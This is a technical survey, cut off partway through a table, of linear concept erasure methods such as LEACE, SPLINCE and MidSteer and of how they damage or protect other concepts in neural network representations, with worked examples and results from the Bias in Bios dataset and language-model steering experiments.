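# Techniques for limiting collateral damage in linear concept erasure

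## What linear erasure removes and how damage to other concepts is measured

Linear concept erasure methods edit a neural network's internal vectors so that no linear classifier can predict a chosen property of the input from them. Researchers use these methods to stop a system from relying on an attribute such as gender or race, or to find out how much a model depends on a concept by removing it and observing how the outputs change. Both uses require an edit that leaves everything else unchanged, but the edit often damages other concepts because the directions that carry one concept usually carry part of another.

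A neural network turns each input into a list of d numbers, called a hidden vector, and transforms that vector layer by layer. In many of the smaller models in this literature d is 768, and in large language models it is several thousand. Linear erasure relies on the observation that many concepts correspond to directions in this d-dimensional space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) calls a representation linear when each feature of the input has its own direction and the hidden vector is the sum of these directions, each scaled by how strongly the feature is present. The best-known example comes from word embeddings, which are vectors that represent single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". If gender is a direction, erasing gender means removing the differences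 between vectors along that direction.

### Linear guardedness

Let X be the hidden vector of a random input and Z the target concept, the one to erase. The edit is an affine map, r(x) = Px + b, where P is a d × d matrix and b is a constant vector. The same map applies to every input and needs no labels after it has been fitted on labelled examples.

Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, formally defined the goal of such an edit. They take the lowest cross-entropy loss that a family of classifiers can reach on Z without access to the vector, and subtract the lowest loss the family can reach with access to it. If the difference is smaller than a small ε, the vectors are guarded against that family. For linear classifiers, this means that none does appreciably better than one that ignores the vector and always outputs the label proportions.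 Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, extended the definition to every convex loss. In their version, X linearly guards Z when no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor.

This condition sounds hard to check, since it concerns all linear predictors and all convex losses. Belrose and colleagues proved that it holds exactly when every class of Z has the same mean vector:

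E[X | Z = j] = E[X] for every class j.

When all classes have the same mean vector, no linear predictor can achieve a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction, provided the loss is convex. A linear predictor's average output over a class equals its output at the class mean, and by Jensen's inequality, variation around that average cannot lower the expected loss. The predictor therefore does no better than if every vector sat at its class mean, and when the means are equal, its output there is the same for every class. Conversely, if two class means differ, adding a small weight along the difference between them to the best constant predictor lowers the cross-entropy loss.

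A second equivalent condition is that the cross-covariance matrix of X and Z is zero. With one indicator variable Z_j per class, each entry of that matrix is

Cov(X_i, Z_j) = P(Z = j) · (E[X_i | Z = j] − E[X_i]).

Each entry is thus the difference between a class mean and the overall mean, weighted by the class's frequency, and is zero when the two means are equal. Guardedness can therefore be checked by computing averages, without training a classifier.

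Two classes with equal means can still differ in spread or shape, and a nonlinear classifier can exploit that. A softmax classifier with several outputs can also recover the concept. Ravfogel and colleagues showed this with four clusters, one in each quadrant of a plane, where opposite quadrants share a label. No straight line separates the labels, but a four-way linear classifier can identify the quadrant, which determines the label. Guardedness is also guaranteed only on the data used to fit the edit. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that on new data a residual difference in means remains, and that for a strong concept its squared size grows with d/n, where n is the number of fitting examples.

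### Kernel, range and rank

After the edit, the cross-covariance is P·Cov(X, Z), so an affine map guards Z exactly when P sends every column of Cov(X, Z) to zero. P is usually a projection, meaning that applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. The directions a projection sends to zero form its kernel, and its outputs form its range. The dimension of the kernel is called the erasure rank, and it is the number of dimensions the edit removes. Erasing a concept with two classes requires removing one dimension, and erasing a concept with k classes requires removing at most k − 1.

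Guardedness constrains a projection's kernel but not its range. In an example from Belrose and colleagues, the first coordinate X₁ and the concept Z are independent, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the second coordinate is X₂ = X₁ + Z. Only X₂ covaries with Z, so the kernel must contain the vertical axis. An orthogonal projection, whose range is perpendicular to its kernel, maps (X₁, X₂) to (X₁, 0). An oblique projection, whose range need not be perpendicular to its kernel, can map it to (X₁, X₁). Both erase Z completely, but the first moves the vectors by a mean squared distance of 2 and the second by only 1, because it uses X₁, which is independent of Z, to preserve part of X₂. Their method, LEACE, always picks the range with the smallest mean squared change.

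### Damage from correlation in the data

Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, attribute the entanglement of concepts to correlation in the data and to the packing of many features into few dimensions. Gender and profession are the standard example of correlated concepts, largely because of one dataset.

In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 short English biographies from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The biographies cover 28 occupations, from professor (118,400 biographies) to rapper (1,406). They inferred a binary gender from the pronouns, which they acknowledge is a simplification. The task is to predict the occupation from the biography without its first sentence, which states the occupation. Women make up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data, and a simple word-based classifier recognised 71% of the male surgeons but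 only 54.5% of the female ones. This difference is the true-positive-rate gap, a common measure of bias in later work. After first names and pronouns were deleted, classifiers still guessed gender correctly 65.5% to 68.2% of the time on a sample with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation. Erasure experiments on this dataset usually take gender as the target concept and profession as the control concept, the one that should survive.

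The way correlation pulls a control concept into the edit follows from a formula that He and colleagues use. Let W be a control concept with two classes, and let q be the share of examples with W = 1. Then

Cov(X, Z) = (1 − q)·c₀ + q·c₁ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀).

Here c₀ and c₁ are the covariances of the vector with the target concept Z inside each class of the control concept W, ρ₀ and ρ₁ are the shares of examples with Z in those classes, and μ₀ and μ₁ are the classes' mean vectors. The last term points along the direction that separates the classes of W, and it grows with the association between W and Z. Erasure must map the whole sum to zero, so the direction it removes tilts towards the control concept.

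He and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the same formula. Erasure makes the left side zero. If W and Z are associated and the classes of W still have different means, the last term is not zero, so the covariances within the classes must cancel it. A guarded representation must therefore either lose the linear signal for W or leave Z linearly readable within at least one class of W. This applies to every edit that achieves linear guardedness, whatever its range.

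Their main example is a set of 19,237 chest radiographs, where the target is the presence of a chest tube and the control is pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Of the 1,423 images with a tube, 88% also show pneumothorax, compared with 11% of the rest. Suppose a linear score separates sick from healthy patients by two standard deviations within each tube group, and so ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one 92% of the time. Under the assumptions of He and colleagues' model (normally distributed scores with equal spread, and unchanged separation within the groups), guardedness lowers this to about 63% when the sick patient has a tube and the healthy one does not. It raises it to about 99% for the reverse pairs, which are rarer.

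### Damage from shared dimensions

The directions that represent two concepts can also overlap when the concepts are uncorrelated in the data. A d-dimensional space holds only d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with d. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store more features than they had dimensions, and found that the networks did so when each feature was rarely active, which they call superposition. One network stored five features in two dimensions by arranging their directions as a pentagon. This causes interference, in which an active feature looks like a faint activation of its neighbours. They caution that it is unclear how far such toy results carry over to real networks.

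The cost to a neighbour is easy to compute for an orthogonal projection. Let v be the unit direction of the target concept, u the unit direction of another concept, and ρ the cosine of the angle between them. Removing v means applying P = I − vvᵀ, which turns u into u − ρv. The squared length of what is left is

‖Pu‖² = 1 − ρ².

At ρ = 0.1 the other concept keeps 99% of its squared length, at ρ = 0.9 it keeps 19%, and at ρ = ±1 it keeps none. In the pentagon, removing one direction reduces the squared length of its two neighbours by about 10% and that of the two features on the far side by about 65%. An oblique projection can leave u intact as long as the two directions do not lie on the same line, but it has to stretch other vectors.

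Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, measured the extreme case, in which two features, A and B, point in exactly opposite directions. Their networks compress 16 features into four dimensions and then reconstruct them. Each feature appears independently of the others, so any damage to A is not due to correlation with B. Removing B's direction raised the mean squared error on A from 0.020 to 0.046, and LEACE raised it to 0.044. Always outputting zero for A would give an error of about 0.041, so after either edit the networks reconstructed A no better than that.

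In real networks, the two causes are harder to tell apart. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference from structural interference, in which features share dimensions because the data makes that arrangement natural. A model trained on text in which most surgeons are men may well place the concepts "surgeon" and "man" close together for that reason.

### Measures of erasure and damage

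Leakage measures how much information about the target concept remains after erasure. The evaluator trains a new classifier, called a probe, to predict the target concept from the edited vectors, and subtracts the accuracy of always guessing the most common class from the probe's accuracy. Avitan and colleagues use a small neural network as the probe, so their figure includes nonlinear traces that linear guardedness does not rule out. A linear probe is a weaker test, and He and colleagues note that on the data used to fit LEACE, a fully trained linear probe scores at chance by construction, so it cannot test the erasure there. Leakage can also be measured separately within each class of the control concept. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) reports that on Bias in Bios most methods leave high leakage of this kind even when they meet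 the limit on ordinary linear leakage, as the result of He and colleagues would suggest.

Control-concept accuracy is the most direct measure of damage. The evaluator trains probes for a control concept on the original and the edited vectors and compares their test accuracy. Comparisons of methods often set a damage budget that limits the drop to a few percentage points. The measure covers only labelled concepts, and the result depends heavily on the choice of control. In experiments on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, Avitan and colleagues test each target against the five attributes most correlated with it and the five least correlated. For the target "male", the hardest control is "wearing lipstick", with a correlation of about 0.80 in absolute value.

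Average accuracy can hide a classifier's reliance on the target concept, because in correlated data that reliance gives the right answer for most examples. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy over all combinations of control class and target class, such as male professors, female professors, men in other jobs, and women in other jobs. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, report worst-group accuracy on Bias in Bios while varying the correlation between gender and profession in the training data. They keep the two uncorrelated in the test data, so guessing profession from gender does not help a classifier there.

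A broader measure for language models is the loss on predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). It requires no labels for control concepts and detects damage to anything the model uses for prediction. However, it also rises if the target concept itself was useful for prediction. When Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from every layer of Meta's LLaMA 7B, the loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Some of that increase is collateral damage and some comes from losing the part-of-speech information, but the loss alone can't be used to determine how much comes from each.

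As a control, Belrose and colleagues also removed random subspaces of the same rank, and the loss stayed at 0.69. Removing that many dimensions is therefore harmless in itself, and the harm depends on which dimensions the edit removes. The control is weak, however, because a random k-dimensional subspace contains on average only k/d of the squared length of any given vector, about 2% for 18 dimensions out of 768, while the directions that carry a real concept may hold much more.

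The mean squared change, E‖r(X) − X‖², is the easiest measure to compute because it requires no probe or control labels. It depends only on how far the vectors move, regardless of how the network uses the directions they move in. Holstege and colleagues object that a small change by this measure may still remove information that a particular task depends on.

### Frozen models and newly trained classifiers

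Damage also depends on whether the model that uses the edited vectors is frozen or newly trained. A frozen model keeps the weights it had before the edit, as the later layers of a language model normally do. A newly trained classifier adapts to the edited vectors and can recover information that the edit has moved or shrunk. In the earlier example with X₂ = X₁ + Z, suppose a classifier had learned to estimate X₁ from X₂. If it stays frozen, its input is a constant zero after the orthogonal projection and exactly X₁ after the oblique projection. A new classifier would recover X₁ from the first coordinate after either edit, so testing with it would show no damage.

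Holstege and colleagues proved more generally that if two projections have the same kernel, linear models trained afterwards without regularisation make identical predictions, provided that the training loss has a unique minimum. This is because an invertible linear map carries one set of edited vectors onto the other, so a linear model can learn the same predictions from either set. The kernel alone determines how much linear information a new classifier loses. The range matters for frozen models, and also for new classifiers trained with a penalty on large weights, because using small-scale information requires larger weights.

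Frozen and retrained classifiers also disagree when directions overlap. With ρ = 0.9, a frozen classifier that uses direction u receives 19% of its former signal. A new classifier can align with what remains of u and scale it up, so it may lose little accuracy if other features do not obscure the signal. Probes trained after the edit can therefore understate the harm to a system already in use, and a frozen model can fail even when the information it needs is still present in the vectors.

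Belrose and colleagues tested gender erasure on the Bias in Bios dataset, using vectors from the language model BERT, and reported results with and without retraining the profession classifier. Accuracy was 79.3% on the original vectors, 77.3% on the edited ones, and 78.1% after retraining. The gap in true-positive rate between women and men, combined over all professions, fell from 0.198 to 0.084 with erasure, then rose to 0.158 after retraining. Retraining thus regained 0.8 points of accuracy but reversed about two thirds of the reduction in bias.

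## Erasing a concept with the smallest possible edit

An affine map linearly guards a concept when multiplying its matrix P by the cross-covariance between the vectors and the concept labels gives zero. Of all such maps, LEACE changes the vectors least on average. Fitting it requires only means and covariances, not a trained classifier.

### Deriving the edit

Let Σ_XX be the covariance matrix of the hidden vector X, and Σ_XZ its cross-covariance matrix with the target concept Z. If both X and Z have mean zero, LEACE solves this problem:

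minimise E‖PX − X‖² subject to PΣ_XZ = 0.

The squared length is a sum over the d coordinates, and coordinate i of PX depends only on row i of P, so the problem splits into d smaller ones. For each coordinate X_i, the solution is the linear combination of X₁, …, X_d that has zero covariance with Z and is closest to X_i in mean squared error.

These small problems would be easy if the coordinates were uncorrelated and had variance 1. The mean squared difference between two linear combinations would then equal the squared distance between their coefficient vectors, and an orthogonal projection of the coefficients would give the closest combination. Real coordinates are correlated, so LEACE first transforms them into uncorrelated ones.

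1. Whitening: multiply X by W = Σ_XX^(−1/2), the inverse square root of the covariance matrix. The whitened vector WX has the identity matrix as its covariance, and its cross-covariance with Z is WΣ_XZ.
2. Projection: let Q be the orthogonal projection onto the space that the columns of WΣ_XZ span. Subtracting QWX from WX removes all covariance with Z.
3. Unwhitening: multiply by W⁻¹ to return to the original coordinates.

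Together the steps give P = I − W⁻¹QW. If X never varies in some directions, Σ_XX has no inverse, so a pseudoinverse is used instead. It inverts the matrix only along the directions in which X varies.

When the mean of X is not zero, a bias term b = E[X] − P·E[X] keeps the mean where it was. Adding a constant has no effect on the covariance with Z, so moving the mean cannot help the erasure, and it would add its own squared length to the cost. The full formula is

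r(x) = x − W⁻¹QW(x − E[X]).

For a concept with two classes, Σ_XZ has effectively one column. Call it σ. It points along the difference between the two class means, and the formula simplifies to

r(x) = x − t(x)·σ, with t(x) = σᵀΣ_XX⁻¹(x − E[X]) / (σᵀΣ_XX⁻¹σ).

t(x) is proportional to the least-squares prediction of Z from x, minus that prediction's average. LEACE therefore moves each vector parallel to the line through the class means, by a distance that depends on how strongly all its coordinates together indicate one class. An orthogonal projection moves vectors parallel to the same line, but by a distance that depends on their position along σ. This removes all variation along σ, much of which may be unrelated to Z.

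Both edits have the same kernel and differ only in their range. The orthogonal projection leaves vectors perpendicular to σ unchanged, whereas LEACE leaves unchanged the vectors, measured from the mean, for which t is zero. The two coincide only if σ is an eigenvector of Σ_XX, meaning that multiplying σ by the covariance matrix scales it without changing its direction. Otherwise, LEACE is an oblique projection and moves the vectors less.

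### A worked example with two coordinates

Suppose X has mean zero and covariance matrix [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]], and Z covaries only with the first coordinate, so that σ = (c, 0) for some number c. The whitening matrix is

W = (√5/3)·[[2, −1], [−1, 2]].

It turns σ into a multiple of (2, −1), and Q is the orthogonal projection onto that direction. Removing this component and multiplying by W⁻¹ = (1/√5)·[[2, 1], [1, 2]] gives

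P = [[0, 0.8], [0, 1]].

LEACE therefore maps (x₁, x₂) to (0.8x₂, x₂). It discards x₁ and puts in its place the best linear guess of x₁ from x₂, a coordinate that has no covariance with Z. The mean squared change is

E(x₁ − 0.8x₂)² = 1 − 2·0.8·0.8 + 0.8² = 0.36.

The orthogonal projection maps (x₁, x₂) to (0, x₂), with a mean squared change of E[x₁²] = 1. Both edits erase Z equally well, but the mean squared change is almost three times as large for the orthogonal projection.

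LEACE moves vectors less than the orthogonal projection on average, but it can move individual vectors farther. For example, LEACE moves the point (1, 1) to (0.8, 1), a distance of 0.2, and the point (1, −1) to (−0.8, −1), a distance of 1.8. The orthogonal projection moves each point by 1. LEACE has the smaller average edit because points like (1, 1) are much more common when the coordinates have a correlation of 0.8. On inputs that break the usual correlations, LEACE can do more damage than the orthogonal projection.

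### Why one edit is smallest under every norm

Ordinary squared distance weights all directions equally, but a neural network is more sensitive to some directions than others. A more general measure of a change v is vᵀMv, where M is a positive semidefinite matrix that can weight directions differently. Belrose and colleagues proved that the same edit, LEACE, is optimal for every such M. In axes that make M diagonal, the measure is a weighted sum of the squared errors in each coordinate. Each error depends only on its own row of P, so the edit that minimises every error separately also minimises the sum, whatever the weights.

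If M = uuᵀ, where u holds the weights of a frozen linear classifier, the objective is the mean squared change in that classifier's scores. LEACE therefore minimizes this change for every frozen linear classifier, among all affine edits that guard Z.

The smallest edit that erases a concept can still remove all the information another classifier uses. In the worked example, a classifier that uses the score x₁ − 0.8x₂ receives 0.8x₂ − 0.8x₂ = 0 for every input after LEACE. This score is the best linear predictor of Z, so a control concept that depends on it is erased along with the target. No choice of weights in M can prevent this, because every choice gives the same edit. Protecting a particular control concept requires an additional constraint.

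Unlike an orthogonal projection, LEACE's edit also does not depend on the coordinate system. *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that mixing the coordinates with an invertible matrix leaves every linear prediction possible but changes what an orthogonal projection removes. Edits that measure angles with the exact covariance matrix, including LEACE, avoid this. Jin and colleagues add that this does not make covariance the right measure of meaning, since other consistent choices of geometry exist.

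### What the guarantee leaves open

The guarantee covers linear predictors judged by a convex loss, such as cross-entropy. Nonlinear classifiers may still recover the concept, and as He and colleagues point out, even a linear score with equal class means can rank one class above the other. Suppose a score is always 1 for class A, while for class B it is 0 in 90% of cases and 10 in the rest. Both classes have a mean of 1, yet a threshold at 0.5 classifies 95% of examples correctly if the classes are equally common. Training with cross-entropy would not find this threshold, because a constant prediction already has the lowest loss, but someone who looked at the distribution of scores could.

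The guarantee also assumes exact means and covariances, but in practice they are estimated from a sample. A poor estimate of Σ_XX makes the edit larger than necessary but does not affect the erasure, because W⁻¹QW maps every column of Σ_XZ to itself for any invertible W. But a poor estimate of Σ_XZ puts the wrong direction in the kernel.

Suppose the vectors have 768 uncorrelated coordinates with variance 1 within each class, the classes are equally common, and the class means are two standard deviations apart. Removing the difference of means estimated from 100 examples leaves about 88% of the true squared difference in new data. With 10,000 examples, about 7% remains.

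Oblique projections can also lengthen vectors, which orthogonal ones cannot do. In the worked example, (0, 1) becomes (0.8, 1), which is 28% longer. When Belrose and colleagues edited every layer of a language model in turn, the vectors at certain layers of some models grew until the output was no longer a number. With exact covariances, LEACE cannot increase the total variance of the fitting data, because the part it removes is uncorrelated with the part it leaves. The growth therefore probably came from numerical error or from vectors unlike the fitting data. To prevent it, they blended the LEACE matrix with the orthogonal projection whenever the estimated total variance would otherwise rise. The blend still guards the concept, because both matrices send Σ_XZ to zero.

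The smallest edit that erases a concept can still be large. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) treats an entire second embedding as the concept to erase from a first one. In its example, the cross-covariance matrix is invertible, so its columns span the whole space and the eraser's kernel must contain every direction. Exact LEACE therefore maps every input to zero. It erases even the features that have only a small covariance with the second embedding, because the constraint requires zero covariance.

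### The 2023 test on Bias in Bios

The first evidence that LEACE does little damage in practice came from erasing gender in the Bias in Bios dataset. Belrose and colleagues represented each biography by a single vector from the last layer of BERT and compared LEACE with two older methods. INLP (iterative nullspace projection) repeatedly trains a linear classifier for the concept and removes the direction it uses. RLACE trains an orthogonal projection against a classifier trained to recover the concept. Only LEACE reduced gender prediction to chance with a small edit, although RLACE came close. LEACE removed one dimension and ran about a hundred times faster than RLACE.

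The profession classifier, which was not refitted after the edit, lost two points of accuracy, and its gap in true-positive rate between women and men fell by more than half. The correlation between this gap and the share of women in each profession fell from 0.867 to 0.392.

Some of the lost accuracy may come from no longer having gender as a clue to profession, rather than from collateral damage. The remaining gap in true-positive rates is also consistent with successful erasure. Linear guardedness makes the average score for each profession equal for women and men across the whole dataset. The true-positive rate is calculated only over people who actually work in a profession, and it depends on which profession gets the highest score, so it can still differ between women and men.

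The experiment used one dataset, one model and one control concept, and it did not compare LEACE with an orthogonal projection that has the same kernel. The part-of-speech experiment on LLaMA 7B made that comparison using SAL, an orthogonal projection that removes the same directions as LEACE from a given set of vectors. The loss rose to 3.24 bits per byte with SAL, compared with 1.73 with LEACE. SAL also lacks a bias term, so LEACE's oblique range may not account for the whole difference.

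### Smaller edits that use more information

LEACE is optimal among affine functions of x. Edits that can use the true label, or any function of x, can be smaller still. They all follow one pattern:

r = x − Σ_XZ Σ_ff⁺ (f − E[Z]),

where f is a prediction of Z, Σ_ff is the covariance matrix of that prediction, and ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse. LEACE results when f is the best linear prediction of Z from x. Free Form LEACE uses the best prediction of any kind, E[Z|x], and Oracle LEACE uses the label Z itself.

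For a concept with two classes, the mean squared change is ‖σ‖²/Var(f), where f is the prediction of Z, so a better prediction allows a smaller edit. In the worked example, suppose the best linear prediction explains a quarter of the variance of Z and the best nonlinear prediction explains half. The mean squared change is then 0.36 for LEACE, 0.18 for Free Form LEACE, and 0.09 for Oracle LEACE. If a linear function of x predicts Z perfectly, all three methods make the same edit.

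EleutherAI, which helped develop LEACE, describes Oracle LEACE as a regression in reverse. The method predicts each hidden vector from its concept label, subtracts the prediction, and shifts the result to preserve the overall mean. For two classes of equal size whose means differ by δ, this adds δ/2 to every vector in one class and subtracts δ/2 from every vector in the other. Both class means move to their midpoint, and the arrangement of vectors within each class does not change.

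The drawback is that the edit depends on the label. Suppose the original coordinates are whole numbers, like the brightness values of pixels, and the edit adds 0.3 in one class and subtracts 0.3 in the other. The class means are equal after the edit, but the digits after the decimal point reveal the class of every example. In preliminary experiments at EleutherAI, neural networks trained from scratch on such data often predicted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) warns of the same problem in quadratic LEACE, a version that also removes information available to quadratic classifiers.

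*Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* explains the problem geometrically. Images fill a cube of possible pixel values, and transforming each class separately turns that cube into a differently shaped box for each one. A sufficiently flexible network can learn to tell the boxes apart. Ordinary LEACE cannot add information in this way, because it applies the same function to every vector regardless of its label. EleutherAI therefore recommends Oracle LEACE mainly for frozen models, which cannot adapt to the traces it leaves. Oracle LEACE also needs a label for every input, which limits it to research on labelled data.

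Free Form LEACE avoids both problems because it depends only on x. EleutherAI derives it from the oracle result. Any function of x has the same covariance with Z as with E[Z|x], so one can replace the label with E[Z|x] and solve the same regression. No other function of x can guard the concept with a smaller change.

E[Z|x] is hard to estimate in hundreds or thousands of dimensions. EleutherAI suggests training a neural network to do it, but demonstrates the method only on a toy problem with a known exact value. An inaccurate estimate can also break the guarantee. If the network is overconfident, its predictions vary too much, which makes Σ_ff too large, and the formula removes too little. LEACE is less vulnerable to this because its linear prediction comes from the same covariances that define guardedness.

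### Steering vectors and MidSteer

People who work with language models often use a simpler method. They subtract the mean hidden vector for inputs without the concept from the mean for inputs with it, and scale the result to length 1. During text generation, they remove each hidden vector's component along this direction. This is a form of activation steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by editing its hidden vectors as it runs.

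*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves that this edit equals LEACE when the data have mean zero and identity covariance. Under those conditions, LEACE's whitening matrix is the identity and its bias term is zero, which leaves an orthogonal projection. The two edits also match when the difference of means is an eigenvector of the covariance matrix and perpendicular to the overall mean. Hidden vectors in real models have strongly correlated coordinates and rarely meet either condition, so the simple edit usually moves them further than necessary.

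To see what side effects this has, Gaintseva and colleagues erased the concepts "horse" and "dog" from Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, two families of open language models. They edited the output of every self-attention layer, which moves information between token positions. They computed the covariance matrix from 50,000 general prompts, although in a related test on Llama 2, using more than about 5,000 changed the results little. They then gave the models 80 prompts about each concept, such as a request for a short story about a horse, and generated ten answers to each. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 10 for how strongly it featured the concept.

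They also varied the edit's strength by multiplying the subtracted part by a factor β. The table gives the score for horses, then the average score for five other concepts (motorcycles, cows, pigs, dogs and legislators) on prompts about those concepts. A good edit lowers the first score without changing the second.

| Model | Edit | No edit | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 3 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
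| Llama 2 7B | Simple steering | 8.6 / 8.5 | 8.6 / 8.5 | 8.4 / 8.4 | 1.5 / 2.5 | 0.4 / 0.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | LEACE | 8.6 / 8.5 | 8.5 / 8.4 | 5.0 / 7.8 | 0.2 / 4.0 | 0.0 / 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Simple steering | 8.7 / 8.5 | 8.6 / 8.5 | 8.0 / 8.0 | 3.6 / 4.4 | 1.2 / 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | LEACE | 8.7 / 8.5 | 8.5 / 8.5 | 6.9 / 8.5 | 0.6 / 8.4 | 0.2 / 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Simple steering | 8.7 / 8.5 | 8.7 / 8.5 | 8.7 / 8.5 | 8.5 / 8.5 | 2.9 / 4.6 |
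| Qwen2.5 14B | LEACE | 8.7 / 8.5 | 8.7 / 8.5 | 8.0 / 8.4 | 3.0 / 8.4 | 1.2 / 8.2 |

The same β can have different effects in the two methods, so the fairest comparison is between settings that suppress horses equally. On Qwen2.5 14B, LEACE at β = 3 and simple steering at β = 4 both bring the horse score to about 3. The other concepts then average 8.4 with LEACE and 4.6 with simple steering. For dogs on Qwen2.5 7B, LEACE lowers the dog score to 3.2 and leaves the other concepts at an average of 8.0, while simple steering lowers it to 3.9 and leaves them at 4.9. LEACE also does less damage than simple steering on Llama 2, but the other concepts have lost half their score by the time the horse score nears zero. Simple steering at β = 4 leaves almost nothing of any concept there, which suggests that the text itself has broken down.

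The β = 1 column matters most for erasure because it is the only one where the edit meets the condition for linear guardedness. The cross-covariance between the edited vectors and the concept is (1 − β)·Σ_XZ. At β = 2 it is as large as before the edit but with the opposite sign, and at β = 3 it is twice as large, so a newly trained linear classifier could easily read the concept from these vectors. At β = 1, the models still wrote about horses almost as much as before, probably because the edit applied only to the self-attention outputs and the word "horse" in the prompt could still affect later layers by other routes. The experiment supports the LEACE direction as a less harmful one to push along, but the strong suppression came from pushing past β = 1, where the concept is linearly erased.

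MidSteer, the method that gives the paper its name, replaces one concept with another. It finds the smallest affine edit after which the vectors have the covariance with the source concept that they originally had with the replacement. For one concept of each kind, the formula is

r(x) = x + t(x)·(σ₂ − σ₁),

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the cross-covariances with the source and the replacement, and t(x) is the score for the source concept from the LEACE formula. If σ₂ is zero, this is LEACE. The alternative is to use LEACE at β = 2 or above, which reverses the sign of the concept and so works in both directions. When Gaintseva and colleagues turned horses into motorcycles in Llama 2 at β = 3, LEACE also lowered the motorcycle score on prompts about motorcycles from 9.7 to 3.4. MidSteer left it at 9.8.

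At high strength, MidSteer damages concepts similar to the one it replaces. When MidSteer replaced chihuahuas with muffins, β = 3 cut the chihuahua score from 9.8 to 0.2, while the dog score was still 9.5. At β = 5, the dog score fell to 3.7 and muffins began to appear in answers about dogs. The wolf score fell from 9.5 to 8.0, and the legislator score only from 8.8 to 8.5. LEACE at the same strength left the dog score at 9.2. MidSteer's damage grows with similarity to the source concept, so an average over loosely related concepts would hide most of it.

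The results are less clear for abstract concepts. Gaintseva and colleagues tried to turn toxicity into helpfulness, and used an automatic classifier to score the toxicity of the models' continuations of provocative prompts. On Llama 2 at β = 5, MidSteer lowered the toxicity score from 0.371 to 0.281, while the average score for four unrelated concepts, such as politeness and mathematics, stayed at about 8.5. LEACE with its sign reversed lowered toxicity to 0.346 with equally little damage. Simple steering did not reduce toxicity, and the average score for the unrelated concepts fell to 3.1. On Qwen2.5 14B, which started at 0.265, MidSteer raised toxicity slightly at β = 1 to 3 and ended at 0.256, higher than either of the other methods.

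## Protecting named concepts during erasure

LEACE makes the smallest edit that erases the target, regardless of what else the edit removes. A user who has labels for a control concept can protect it by adding a constraint to the search for the smallest edit. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters added such a constraint to LEACE. They called the method SPLICE in the first version of their paper, from June 2025, and SPLINCE in the version published at NeurIPS 2025.

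### The SPLINCE constraint

Let Y be the label of the control concept and Σ_XY the cross-covariance of the hidden vector with it. For vectors with mean zero, SPLINCE solves this problem:

minimise E‖PX − X‖² subject to PΣ_XZ = 0 and PΣ_XY = Σ_XY.

The objective and the first constraint are the same as in LEACE. The second constraint keeps the covariance with Y unchanged. For a control concept with two classes, this keeps the difference between the class means the same in every coordinate. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters conjecture that the information a task needs lies in the directions that covary with its label.

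The solution is

P = W⁻¹V(UᵀV)⁻¹UᵀW,

where W is the whitening matrix from LEACE. The columns of U are an orthonormal basis of all directions perpendicular to the columns of WΣ_XZ. The columns of V are an orthonormal basis of the space that contains the columns of WΣ_XY and every direction perpendicular to both whitened cross-covariances. Reading from right to left, the formula whitens the vector, drops the target's directions, rebuilds a full vector inside the space that V spans, and unwhitens the result. Setting V = U gives LEACE. Vectors whose mean is not zero need the same kind of bias term as in LEACE.

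The formula is easier to interpret when Z and Y have two classes each. Let ẑ(x) and ŷ(x) be the least-squares predictions of Z and Y from x, minus their averages. Let e(x) be the part of ẑ(x) that is uncorrelated with ŷ(x). With σ again the cross-covariance with Z, the two edits are

LEACE: r(x) = x − σ·ẑ(x)/Var(ẑ)

SPLINCE: r(x) = x − σ·e(x)/Var(e)

Both move each vector parallel to σ. LEACE moves it by a distance that depends on everything that predicts Z, including evidence that also predicts Y. SPLINCE ignores the shared evidence, which is why the covariance with Y does not change. It has less evidence to work with and must make a larger edit to erase Z completely:

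mean squared change of SPLINCE = (mean squared change of LEACE) / (1 − c²),

where c is the correlation between ẑ and ŷ. With several control labels, c² becomes the share of the variance of ẑ that the predictions of all these labels explain together. Adding another protected concept can therefore raise the cost but never lower it.

The two methods coincide when c = 0 or, in the general case, when the columns of WΣ_XZ are perpendicular to those of WΣ_XY. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters point out that being perpendicular in the original coordinates is not enough, because whitening changes angles. A solution exists only if the two sets of whitened columns share no direction. For two-class concepts, this rules out c = 1 and c = −1. Covariances estimated from a sample almost never line up exactly, so the formula usually returns a matrix even when the two concepts are practically inseparable. A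 very large edit is a sign of this problem.

### The cost in the two-coordinate example

In the earlier example, the covariance matrix is [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]] and Z covaries only with the first coordinate. Every edit that erases Z must discard x₁ and can replace it only with a multiple of x₂. The direction of the protected covariance determines which multiple. The table shows four possible control concepts. Its last column gives the share of the linearly predictable variance of Y that a new linear predictor can still explain after the edit.

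| Direction of Cov(X, Y) | c | SPLINCE maps (x₁, x₂) to | Mean squared change | Predictable variance of Y that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 1) | 0 | (0.8x₂, x₂) | 0.36 | 100% |
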